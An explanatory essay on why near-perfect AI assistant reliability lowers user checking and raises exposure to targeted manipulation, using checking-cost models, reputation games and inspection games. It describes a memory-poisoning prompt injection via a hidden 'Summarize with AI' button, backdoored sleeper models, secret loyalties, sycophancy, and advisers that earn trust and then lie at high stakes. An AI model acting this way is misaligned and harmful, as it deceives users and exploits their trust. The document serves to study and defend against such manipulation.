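# Why near-perfect reliability can make rare, targeted manipulation by AI assistants more dangerous

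## The claim and the terms it uses

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Users decide how much to check each answer, and a long run of good answers gives them a reason to check less. Checking less saves time and does little harm as long as the remaining mistakes are random and mostly small, but it could do a lot of harm if somebody can choose which answers are false. The worry is that an assistant that is almost always right may leave its users more exposed to the rare answer that someone has altered on purpose.

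Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) describe an invented case of this kind. A company's chief financial officer asks an assistant to compare cloud computing suppliers. The assistant returns a detailed analysis that strongly favours one supplier, and the company commits millions to a multi-year contract. Weeks earlier, the officer had clicked a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog post. The button carried a hidden instruction to recommend that supplier, which the assistant stored in its memory. Even if the assistant had answered several hundred of the officer's earlier questions correctly, the officer could not have used that record to judge whether this recommendation was sound. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 real hidden prompts of this kind from 31 companies, some of them on health and finance sites, though how well they worked varied from one assistant to another.

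### The argument in four steps

The argument behind the worry has four steps. Each needs its own evidence, because each could fail while the others hold.

1. As an assistant's reliability rises, its users' scrutiny falls.
2. As scrutiny falls, a larger share of false answers gets through.
3. Somebody can place false answers where the stakes are high and checks are absent.
4. Targeted manipulation therefore grows in importance, or in total harm, as ordinary error falls.

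*Reliability* is the share of an assistant's answers, on a stated kind of task, that are correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, defines it more loosely as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. By that standard, an assistant that slants its answers for its developer's benefit could count as reliable, so the narrower definition suits this argument better. *Scrutiny* is the effort a user spends checking an answer before acting on it. It is a behavior, and it may not match how the user feels about the assistant. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish trust, a state of mind, from overreliance, the act of adopting a wrong output or delegating when one should not. They add that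 people also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload, so even a user who distrusts an assistant may check few of its answers when busy.

Researchers who study how people work with machines have two older terms for failures of checking. In *automation complacency*, a person monitors a system less than the task needs and so detects its failures less well. It appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. In *automation bias*, a person follows an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing other information. This leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) briefly describes both kinds of error. Signing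 the contract in Microsoft's example is an error of commission. If the assistant had only left out the supplier's history of outages, and the officer had never looked for one, that would have been an error of omission.

The second step concerns the *escape rate*, the share of all answers that are wrong and that a user acts on because no check caught them. It depends on how often the assistant is wrong and how often the user misses the error. Even a user who keeps checking may miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists know of two such effects. The *vigilance decrement* is the decline in detection of rare signals the longer people keep watch, and the *low-prevalence effect* is the rise in the share of targets people miss when targets are rare.

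The third step depends on where a false answer comes from. An *ordinary error* is a wrong answer that nobody intended. *Targeted manipulation* is a false or slanted answer that appears only for chosen users, topics or moments and serves an end the user has not agreed to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgements of 272 experts, includes in its definition of overreliance the possibility that malicious actors exploit trust to manipulate people. The definition describes this risk but does not measure how often it occurs.

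### A larger share of harm, or more harm

The fourth step contains two conclusions that are easy to confuse: that manipulation makes up a larger share of the remaining harm, and that total harm increases. An example with invented figures shows the difference. Ten of 100,000 answers are manipulated. An ordinary error does one unit of harm, while a manipulated answer does 100, because whoever placed it targeted a large payment rather than a trivial question.

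| Assistant and user | Ordinary errors that escape | Manipulated answers that escape | Total harm | Share from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% reliable; user catches 60% of false answers | 2,000 | 4 | 2,400 | 17% |
| 99.5% reliable; user still catches 60% | 200 | 4 | 600 | 67% |
| 99.5% reliable; user now catches 10% | 450 | 9 | 1,350 | 67% |

The share rises from 17% to 67% whether or not the user checks less, because any change in checking that affects both kinds of false answer equally leaves the share unchanged. So the weaker conclusion does not need the first two steps. It follows from arithmetic, provided that manipulation does not decline along with ordinary error.

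In this example, lower scrutiny raises the harm from manipulation from 400 units to 900, but total harm still falls by more than 40% because the assistant makes far fewer ordinary mistakes. Total harm would rise above its old level if each manipulated answer did more than 310 times the harm of an ordinary error. It would also do so if the manipulators responded to the weaker checking by placing 22 manipulated answers instead of ten.

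The extra harm from lost scrutiny is also limited. A user who catches 60% of false answers already misses 40%, so if they stop checking altogether, the harm from a fixed number of manipulated answers grows by a factor of 2.5 at most. For a user who used to catch 99%, it can grow by a factor of up to 100. The stronger conclusion therefore depends on how well people checked answers while the assistant was still visibly fallible, and on whether manipulators adapt.

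The table understates the user's risk in one respect, because it assumes that people catch both kinds of false answer equally often. An ordinary error may come with a clumsy explanation, but whoever plans a targeted one can make its explanation more convincing. *When AI Persuades* (2026) paired incorrect outputs with explanations framed to keep people's trust, and participants gave them trust scores close to those for correct outputs. Giving a high score is less risky than spending money, so the result doesn't show how many participants would have acted on the advice with their own money.

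### Where the idea comes from

The first two steps are more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers had automated routine control and left a human operator to watch for trouble. Citing earlier vigilance studies, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time.

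Her account describes a second obstacle to checking, besides boredom. A plant installs a computer because it can decide faster, and on more variables, than a person can. The operator therefore cannot follow its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable. Someone who asks an assistant about an unfamiliar medicine is in much the same position.

Bainbridge doubted two remedies that have since come back under other names. One was to make operators keep a log, which resembles what designers now call *friction*, a step added to a task that slows acceptance of an answer and prompts a check. She observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The other was to raise the rate of computer failures artificially. This resembles a *planted error*, a known mistake that someone inserts on purpose to test or maintain a checker's attention. She thought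 this was unwise because operators would stop trusting the system. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Nobody in the plants Bainbridge describes is trying to deceive the operator. She comes closest to describing deception when she notes that automatic control can camouflage a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She concludes that automatic systems should fail obviously, whereas a manipulator wants to go unnoticed.

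In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li, Yi and Chen (2025), who work in law schools, object to regulators' habit of treating accuracy as the main measure of a good language model. As measured accuracy rises, they argue, users assume that a model that is usually right is right in the case at hand, so they accept what they read and verify less, until an error rate of even 0.1% or 0.2% becomes a serious problem in law or medicine. They call this the "accuracy paradox". They think the same over-trust leaves users open to personalised manipulation, especially when someone shares personal data with a system or uses it over a long period, because the system can then fit its nudges to that person's language and psychological triggers.

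Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument based on other people's studies. They don't compare users of a more accurate assistant with users of a less accurate one, so they mostly assert the first step. They also make a point missing from the table above, that an answer can steer someone without containing a single false statement, through what it stresses and what it omits. Such an answer would pass a test of factual accuracy, so an assistant could in principle score 100% for reliability and still manipulate users. The definition of targeted manipulation therefore has to cover slanted answers as well as false ones.

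### Who does the manipulating

An outside attacker tries to manipulate the assistant from outside the company that runs it. The hidden buttons that Microsoft found are attacks of this kind, although they all came from real businesses rather than criminal groups. A deeper attack would reach the model while its developer is still building it. The attacker could insert a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the *trigger*, is present. A *sleeper model* behaves well until its trigger appears and then misbehaves. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* nobody has yet established how feasible such tampering is in practice.

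An assistant's provider can use it to manipulate users without having to break in. Li and colleagues give advertising as an example: a user reported that ChatGPT, in a conversation about sushi, had nudged them towards buying a nutrition programme and supplied a working link. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether hallucination or a commercial motive was responsible. A more serious possibility is a *secret loyalty*, an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into a model, to advance a particular actor's interests. The provider, a single employee or an intruder could install one.

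A model can also learn to manipulate without anyone planning it. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may reward a model for manipulating its raters. One result is sycophancy, where the assistant tells users what they want to hear. It then slants its answers differently for each person, to get a good rating rather than to serve the user's interest. This fits the definition of targeted manipulation only loosely, since nobody picked the victims, and there is less reason to expect it to cluster around large payments.

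The remedies differ too, because a user can delete an instruction that an outsider planted in an assistant's stored memories, as Microsoft advises, but no such setting exposes a disposition inside the model. It is uncertain how much manipulation of any sort occurs. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found only limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread in the real world, or that it was effective compared with content that people write.

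### How reliable assistants are now

The argument supposes an assistant that is nearly always right. The best models have come close on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The prompts came in families of four close variants. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. They could solve every family on at least some attempt, so they had the underlying ability but lacked consistency.

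These figures probably understate how well the same models do on everyday easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting prompts on which at least one of five trial models had made a mistake, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. But they tested only single questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that systems still commonly make mistakes on more complex tasks, even though many kinds of failure have become rarer.

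Rewording has a similar effect on plain text. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared 21 models. The median model scored 93.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but answered only 77.8% of the questions reliably across different wordings. Of the questions it answered correctly in their original wording, it got 18% wrong in at least one other version.

Users see little of this spread. Someone who asks each question once, in one wording, mostly experiences the single-try reliability, and so gets the run of good answers that the first step of the argument requires. The remaining inconsistency also helps a manipulator, because a user who catches a false answer about a payment has good reason to think it is another ordinary mistake.

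## Models of when checking stops paying

A user can reasonably check less after a long run of good answers, because checking takes time, and once errors are rare enough, that time is worth more than catching them. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026), an independent researcher, calculated the point at which this happens. The paper was meant to measure how much time AI really saves and doesn't consider manipulators, but its model of checking makes the first two steps of the argument precise enough to calculate with, and a manipulator is easy to add.

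### How long to check

An assistant produces a draft, such as a one-page brief with figures from company accounts. With probability q the draft contains a defect, meaning something that the person who asked for it would send back. The user checks it for V minutes. If there is a defect, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

A check that lasts κ minutes therefore finds 63% of defects, and one twice as long finds 86%. Lijo took this curve from the theory of search that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946. The curve describes someone who looks steadily but doesn't know where the defect is, so each further minute has the same chance of finding a defect that is still hidden.

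A defect that the user finds costs R minutes to repair. A defect that escapes costs c minutes later on, and somebody else may have to spend them. The user wants the lowest expected total of minutes, so another minute of checking is worthwhile only if it saves more than a minute on average. The first minute saves about q(c − R)/κ: the chance that there is a defect, times the saving from catching it, times the chance of catching it in that minute. Later minutes save less, because the user may already have found the defect. If even the first minute saves less than it costs, the user should not check at all. This is the case whenever the error rate is at or below

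q† = κ/(c − R)

When the error rate q is above the threshold q†, the user should check until one more minute of checking saves exactly one minute, which happens after κ × ln(q/q†) minutes. By the detection curve, the user then misses a share q†/q of the errors. The escape rate is the error rate times this share, q × q†/q = q†. Below the threshold, the user doesn't check, so every error escapes and the escape rate is q. The escape rate is therefore min(q, q†), the smaller of the two.

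In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and one that is missed takes up 600 minutes. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Assistant's error rate | Best checking time (minutes) | Share of defects missed | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 4% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 17% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 100% | 0.1% |

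As the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the escape rate does not change. Instead, the user spends less time checking, saving about 11.5 minutes for each tenfold fall in the error rate. The escape rate falls only once the assistant is so reliable that the user has stopped checking.

For simplicity, the model assumes that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairs always work, and that the user never mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one. It also assumes that the user knows the true error rate and cares only about the average time lost, so a 1% risk of losing 600 minutes is no worse than a certain loss of six minutes. A user who especially wanted to avoid the large loss would check for longer.

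### What a manipulator gains

Suppose an attacker inserts a few false answers that are as hard to find as ordinary errors and too rare to change the user's estimate of the error rate. The chance that the user misses one is then the same as the share of defects missed in the table. If the assistant is wrong 5% of the time, the user misses 17% of the false answers. If it is wrong 0.5% of the time, the user stops checking and misses all of them, nearly six times as many.

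The escape rate for ordinary errors falls from 0.85% to 0.5% over the same change. A company that audited a random sample of finished work would see quality improve, even though its staff had lost all protection against an inserted falsehood.

Whether the user ends up worse off with the better assistant depends on how often the attacker inserts falsehoods. The user loses about 14.4 minutes per answer to ordinary errors with the worse assistant and 3 minutes with the better one, counting checking, repairs and escaped defects. If each inserted falsehood does 1,000 hours of damage when it escapes, the better assistant increases total losses only if the attacker falsifies more than about one answer in 4,400. That rate is high for an attack on one person's everyday questions, but perhaps not for an attack on a topic the person asks about every week.

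The loss of checking can increase harm only by a limited factor, because some falsehoods already got through. If checks used to catch a share s of falsehoods, the harm from a fixed number of them grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s), whatever the detection curve. In Lijo's model this factor is q/q†, the old error rate divided by the threshold. It is 5.9 for someone who upgrades from an assistant with a 5% error rate, and about 24 for someone who upgrades from one with a 20% error rate and used to check every draft for 15 minutes.

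The loss of scrutiny mostly helps attackers who use crude falsehoods, because skilled attackers can usually fool careful readers anyway. If a forged figure takes 25 minutes to find on average instead of five, the nine-minute check that suits a 5% error rate finds only 30% of such forgeries, so abandoning the check raises the harm by a factor of only 1.4.

The limit assumes that the user already relied on an assistant. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a worker who can also do the task by hand. In their model, the worker's net gain is proportional to the share of tasks delegated, so the worker does best by delegating all of them or none. A tiny difference in the worker's skill, or in the AI's, can therefore make someone switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything, with or without checks. If a worker switches directly from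 manual work to unchecked delegation, the increase in harm from the assistant's falsehoods can't be expressed as a multiple of the earlier harm, which was zero because the worker wasn't exposed to any of them.

### Users who check according to the stakes

The example assumed that every missed error wastes ten hours. The strongest objection to the argument is that a sensible user would check some answers harder than others. If an error would waste 1,000 hours, the threshold falls to about 0.008%, or one wrong answer in 12,000. No assistant described so far is close to that reliable. The best models that Kelly and colleagues tested gave wrong answers to 2% to 4% of their easy questions. With an assistant that is wrong 0.5% of the time, this user should still check for 20 minutes and would catch more than 98% of the falsehoods. The answers most worth corrupting would then also get the most checking.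 For example, the finance officer in Microsoft's hypothetical case had a strong reason to check because the contract to be signed was worth millions.

The reply doesn't remove the effect entirely. With the 5% assistant, the same user would have checked for 32 minutes and missed one falsehood in 600. With the better assistant, the user misses one in 60, so the manipulator's chance of success rises tenfold. That is a larger increase than in the original example, but the chance is still only 1.7%.

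People respond to stakes, though less reliably than this calculation requires. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had 114 people solve difficult mazes with advice from a simulated AI. People followed wrong advice less often when the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 843 people six questions about small visual details in films, on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Putting money on each answer reduced requests for advice only from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six. It raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 16%, compared with 27% or 28% among people without AI. Both experiments used small sums, so they can't show how people behave when a salary or a house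 is at risk. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American users of AI, and 38.9% named high stakes as a reason for double-checking an answer.

Targeted manipulation can succeed against users who try to check more carefully when the stakes are higher only if at least one of three conditions holds: the stakes are hidden from the person who checks or fall on someone else, checking takes a lot of time or effort, or the user trusts the assistant more than it deserves.

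### Hidden stakes and other people's losses

A user who thinks an error would waste ten hours, when it would really waste 1,000, uses the wrong threshold for checking. If the assistant is wrong 0.5% of the time, this user doesn't check, so an inserted falsehood always passes. It would pass 1.7% of the time if the user knew the stakes. Hiding the stakes makes the falsehood about 60 times as likely to pass, which is ten times the manipulator's gain from the assistant's improvement in the original example. An attacker should therefore prefer to falsify answers that look trivial. For example, a programmer who asks which free software package to use for a minor job may not realise that a bad choice could let a stranger into the company's systems.

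Employees often know how much an error would harm their firm but bear only part of that harm. Suppose that a firm loses 600 minutes to an escaped error, and the employee who should have caught it has to make up only 60. The employee's own threshold is 5/50, or 10%, so that person already has reason to stop checking an assistant that is wrong one time in ten. Huang and colleagues include a similar gap in their model. In their worked example, a correct result brings a worker 14 units of benefit and the institution 26. They find that better AI can lead some workers to delegate too much and leave the institution worse off, even though every worker is acting rationally.

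An employer could pay workers more to keep checking, but the pay required rises as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who earns a bonus for each correct result. The worker's effort changes the result only when the AI is wrong. If the AI's errors become ten times rarer, effort earns the bonus a tenth as often, so the employer has to offer a bonus ten times as large to get the same effort. For simple bonuses like this one, Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Cleverer schemes may cost less, but any scheme that rewards accuracy alone needs pay that grows without limit as p approaches zero. They propose a bonus for catching planted errors. The value of that bonus to the worker does not depend on p.

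Their result extends work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Wharton's summary for managers, says a rational firm may respond by delaying adoption, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to check. Ordinary errors can follow such a pattern, but a manipulator will try to put false answers where the assistant has a reputation for being reliable.

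In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), an AI identifies the best option with some probability, and a worker can also put effort into finding it. The better the AI, the less often the worker's effort matters, so the worker tries less. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the same tension. Athey and colleagues show that the AI's owner may gain by keeping it less reliable than it could be. In their worked example, if the owner and the worker want the same outcome, the owner does better with no AI than with an imperfect one, because a worker without an AI tries hard enough to find the best option every time. If the owner keeps an AI that already succeeds more than half the time, making it slightly worse only lowers the owner's payoff. Removing an AI that succeeds 99% of the time would raise that payoff by only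 about 1%.

### Expensive checks

The threshold rises in proportion to κ, the time it takes to find a defect. If confirming a diagnosis or a legal opinion takes ten hours of expert work instead of five minutes, the threshold for an error that loses the user 1,000 hours is 1%, not 0.008%. At a 1% threshold, a user who understands the stakes perfectly should accept answers unchecked from an assistant that is wrong 0.5% of the time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the same problem for whole economies. It argues that the cost of automating a task is falling faster than the cost of verifying the result, so checking some tasks becomes uneconomic even where it remains technically possible.

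Making checks easier has the opposite effect. While the user is still checking, a more accurate assistant does not change the escape rate, but halving κ halves it. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by varying how hard the AI's errors were to see. With a difficult maze, highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, while describing the path in words did not. When the highlighting also changed colour where the path ran through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer. However, only 15 people saw that version, and an assistant can mark its own error only if something has already detected it.

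For ordinary assistants, the nearest equivalent is a list of sources, and using it takes effort. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they would click on a source, but probably not when rushed, because reading it meant extra work. Time pressure has the same effect as a larger κ, since each minute of checking is harder to spare. A manipulator can also make checking harder by choosing a claim whose only good sources are long, technical or behind a paywall.

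### Too much trust

So far the user has known the assistant's true error rate. Lijo also considers a user who thinks the assistant is m times more reliable than it is, and so believes the error rate to be q/m. Provided that both this user and a well-informed one still do some checking, the over-trusting user lets through m times as many defects. The cost in expected minutes per task is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

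With κ at five minutes and m at ten, the over-trusting user spends about 12 fewer minutes on each task and feels more productive, but the extra escaped defects outweigh this saving, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes per task. The loss is smaller when the user believes the error rate is low enough to stop checking altogether. In the running example, someone who believes that an assistant is wrong 0.5% of the time, when the true figure is 5%, still loses about 16 minutes per task.

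In Lijo's model, trusting the assistant too little does less harm than trusting it too much. A user who thinks the assistant ten times worse than it is wastes about seven minutes per task on needless checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) says that relying on AI too little can do as much harm as relying on it too much, but there under-reliance means rejecting correct answers, which users in Lijo's model never do. That mistake can do far more harm than needless checking, for example when a patient refuses sound medical advice.

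Targeted manipulation leads even a user who keeps careful records to trust an assistant too much. Suppose an assistant is wrong 0.5% of the time overall, but someone has corrupted half of its answers about one supplier. The user's estimate of the error rate is right overall but 100 times too low for that supplier. If an error wastes ten hours and a check takes 30 minutes, the user never checks, and loses on average about 270 minutes more per question about the supplier than someone who knew of the corruption and checked.

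Ignoring manipulation altogether is also a form of over-trust. When the error rate is 0.5% and each ordinary error loses the user ten hours, checking isn't worthwhile. But if even one answer in 29,000 contained a falsehood that would lose the user 1,000 hours, some checking would become worthwhile again. At one in 10,000, a user who couldn't tell which answers were risky should check every answer for about three minutes, and would catch 44% of the false ones. A fully informed user therefore doesn't stop checking just because ordinary errors are rare. However, no user could learn from personal experience that one answer in 10,000 is manipulated.

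### When the detection curve changes

Several of these results depend on the exponential detection curve, in which a defect that is still hidden is equally likely to turn up in each further minute. Lijo also tried two other curves from the Weibull family, which includes the exponential. On one, most easy defects show up at a glance and the rest take very long. On the other, checking achieves little at first and more later, as when a reader has to understand a contract before spotting what is wrong with it. With either curve, the checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate changes as the assistant improves.

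The sixfold rise also changes. The table applies the same costs to each curve, with the Weibull time scale also set at five minutes. The last row assumes that the user can check a short document completely in 20 minutes and that each minute of checking is equally productive.

| How defects come to light | Falsehoods that pass at 5% errors | Falsehoods that pass at 0.5% errors | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
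| Equal chance in every further minute | 17% | 100% | 5.9 times |
| Many at a glance, the rest slowly | 35% | 79% | 2.2 times |
| Few at first, more later | 5% | 100% | 20 times |
| Complete check possible in 20 minutes | 0% | 100% | no finite multiple |

If a glance can expose some errors, it is always worth taking, however rare errors become. At an error rate of 0.5%, for example, the best choice is to look for about 16 seconds, which catches a fifth of the falsehoods. If a complete check is possible, the user should do all of it when the error rate is above 3.4% and none of it below that. In Lijo's own experiment, which used an AI model as the checker, almost every review was all or nothing.

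The constant escape rate also depends on the user deciding beforehand how long to check. If the user instead stops at the first defect, the escape rate rises slightly as the assistant improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are defective to 0.84% when 2% are.

The effect of over-trust is more robust. Lijo proves that, for any detection curve, believing the error rate is lower never gives a user reason to check longer. Over-trust therefore either shortens the work and lets more defects escape, or leaves both unchanged. In 11 of 12 comparisons using the two Weibull curves, the over-trusting user finished faster and let more defects escape.

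## Models of an adviser who earns trust and then exploits it

Somebody who controls an adviser can gain more by choosing when to lie than by lying at a fixed rate whatever the user does, as in the models so far. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who has to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An enemy can claim to be a friend, so only conduct can show reliability. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information, and the theory describes when the adviser gains by exploiting that credibility. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) restates the idea: an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend, because this brings more opportunities later, and the partnership lasts until someone exploits it.

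### Why an enemy tells the truth at first

A small game with invented figures shows the calculation. An adviser, who is either a friend or an enemy, knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions. A friend always tells the truth, an assumption that *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) also attributes to Sobel. For each question, the receiver picks a number between 0 (certainly no) and 1 (certainly yes), and loses the square of the distance between that number and the right answer, multiplied by the question's stake. An enemy gains whatever the receiver loses. The receiver learns the right answer after each question, so a single lie exposes an enemy.

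Suppose the receiver thinks the adviser is 90% likely to be a friend, and the second question matters w times as much as the first. An enemy who lies on the first question, when the receiver expects the truth, gains 1. On the second question, the receiver ignores the exposed enemy and picks one half, so the enemy gains another 0.25w. An enemy who waits gains nothing on the first question, then gains 0.9² × w, or 0.81w, by lying on the second. The enemy does better by waiting only if the second question matters more than about 1.8 times as much as the first. Otherwise, it lies at once. If the receiver were only 60% sure of the adviser, the second question would have to matter about nine times as much for waiting to be better.

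When an enemy does better by waiting for the large question, friends and enemies both answer the small questions truthfully, so a correct answer is no evidence that the adviser is a friend. The receiver should still put the chance of an enemy at 10% when the large question arrives, no matter how many small ones the adviser got right.

People don't reason this way at first. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had 417 people, mostly students in Paris, play a 20-question game of this kind. The fifth question usually counted five times as much as each of the others. In the standard version, a fifth of the advisers were computers that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver's answers were from the truth. Receivers knew that human advisers lied half the time on average, but not what those advisers earned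 by lying.

About 28% of the human advisers told the truth four times and then lied on the fifth question, twice the share that the standard theory of rational players predicts. They earned 361 points over the first five questions, against 292 for those who lied sooner. A receiver who had seen four true answers was more likely to be facing a person about to lie than a truthful computer. Yet 57% of such receivers followed the advice more and more closely through the fifth question, and only 24% grew trusting and then turned cautious on the fifth.

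Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to a plausible mistake, treating lies as random when the adviser is choosing when to lie. If human advisers did lie at random half the time, only one in 16 would tell the truth four times in a row, so a receiver who heard four truths could be 80% sure of facing a computer. Experience can correct the mistake. When receivers also knew what the advisers stood to gain, the tactic paid clearly better in the first two games but not in the next three. Users of an AI assistant have fewer chances to learn, because nobody tells them the right answer after every question.

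### An inspection game

The enemy in Sobel's model chooses when to lie, while an inspection game models how often to lie when the other side may check. The inspection game here is an illustration with invented figures.

In this model, checking takes the user effort k and catches every bad answer, and an undetected bad answer does harm H. Ordinary errors occur at rate e, and a manipulator adds false answers at rate m. Checking is worthwhile when (e + m) × H exceeds k, which means the rate of bad answers, e + m, exceeds k/H. This is a simpler form of the earlier checking threshold.

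If ordinary errors alone exceed k/H, the user checks everything and manipulation can't succeed. Below that level, neither side can stick to one course. If the user never checked, the manipulator would falsify so many answers that checks became worthwhile. If the user always checked, the manipulator would stop, and the checks would be a waste. The two sides are in balance only when the user is indifferent between checking and not checking:

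m = k/H − e

With k = 1 and H = 200, the threshold is 0.5%.

| Ordinary error rate | Manipulation rate | All bad answers | Share from manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 80% |
| 0.01% | 0.49% | 0.5% | 98% |

The manipulator must also be indifferent between giving a true answer and a false one. Suppose the manipulator gains 100 from a false answer that passes and loses 900 from one that the user catches. For the balance to hold, the user must then check a random 10% of answers. That figure doesn't depend on the error rate, so 0.45% of answers are bad and go uncaught, however reliable the assistant is.

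Manipulation therefore replaces ordinary error one for one, and total harm stays the same. The user also doesn't benefit from the better assistant, since the average loss per answer, from checks and missed errors, is one unit in every row of the table. But the game doesn't support the first step of the argument, because below the threshold the user's scrutiny doesn't fall as reliability rises. It supports only the weaker version of the fourth step, that manipulation's share of the harm grows.

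### Changing the assumptions

The one-for-one replacement depends on three assumptions: that checks are perfect, that every bad answer does the same harm, and that the manipulator adjusts to the user's scrutiny. The next table changes them one at a time. The user's loss includes the effort spent on checking.

| Version of the game | Bad answers as ordinary errors fall from 0.4% to 0.01% | User's loss per answer |
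|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5%, then 0.5% | 1, then 1 |
| Checks catch only a fifth of manipulated answers | 0.9%, then 2.46% | 1.8, then 4.9 |
| Manipulated answers do 100 times the harm, and the user knows | 0.401%, then 0.015% | 1, then 1 |
| Manipulated answers do 100 times the harm, and the user doesn't know | 0.5%, then 0.5% | 19, then 88 |
| Manipulator can falsify only one answer in 10,000 | 0.41%, then 0.02% | 0.82, then 0.04 |

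When checks are imperfect, an assistant that makes fewer ordinary errors can be worse for its user. If a check catches every ordinary error but only one in five manipulated answers, an assistant that makes one fewer ordinary error can give five more manipulated answers before checking becomes worthwhile again.

Unequal harm alone does not increase the total loss. A user who knows that manipulated answers are 100 times as damaging will tolerate only a hundredth as many, so the total loss stays at one unit. The loss grows when the stakes are hidden from the user, as in Lijo's model. For a user who puts the harm of every bad answer at 200, it rises more than fourfold as the assistant improves.

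The result reverses if the manipulator has few chances to corrupt answers. A manipulator who can corrupt only one answer in 10,000 never gives the user a reason to check, so every false answer passes. The user is still much better off, because so few answers are corrupted. This may be the most realistic row for most users today, since nobody has shown that manipulation of assistants affects anywhere near one answer in 200. One of the other rows could apply to a topic that an attacker has singled out.

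The game also assumes that the user knows the overall rate of bad answers. A user who counts only the mistakes that are discovered will estimate that rate at 0.01% or less and stop checking. Nothing in the game would then limit manipulation to 0.49%.

### Audits as deterrence

The user does much better if they can commit to checking. Suppose a firm announces that it will check slightly more than 10% of answers, chosen at random, whether or not each check seems worthwhile. Manipulation now loses money on average, so a rational manipulator stops. With ordinary errors at 0.01%, the firm loses only about 0.12 units per answer instead of one. Most of the benefit comes from falsehoods that the manipulator never tries, so counting the errors caught would not measure it.

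Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, take the same idea from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described offenders as weighing the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. They model two AI systems, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to inspect them. At the balance point, the solver misbehaves at a rate of

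(a + f) / (g + f)

where a is the cost of an audit, f the cost of a false alarm and g the auditor's reward for a catch. Without false alarms this is a/g, the counterpart of k/H.

The solver's penalty doesn't appear in the formula. A harsher penalty lets the auditor deter misconduct with less inspection, so the auditor inspects less often and the rate of misconduct doesn't change. In the illustration above, raising the manipulator's loss from 900 to 1,900 would halve the user's checking to 5% and let slightly more bad answers through, 0.475% instead of 0.45%. If the checking rate were fixed in advance, the harsher penalty would halve the rate needed to deter manipulation. Harsher penalties therefore add to the deterrent effect of audits only if something prevents the auditor from cutting back on inspections in response.

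A firm may be tempted to check a highly reliable assistant less often. If the assistant's error rate is 0.01%, the firm makes 10,000 checks, on average, for every bad answer it finds. An accountant reviewing the budget would see that the checks almost never catch anything, but that would also be true if they were successfully deterring manipulation.

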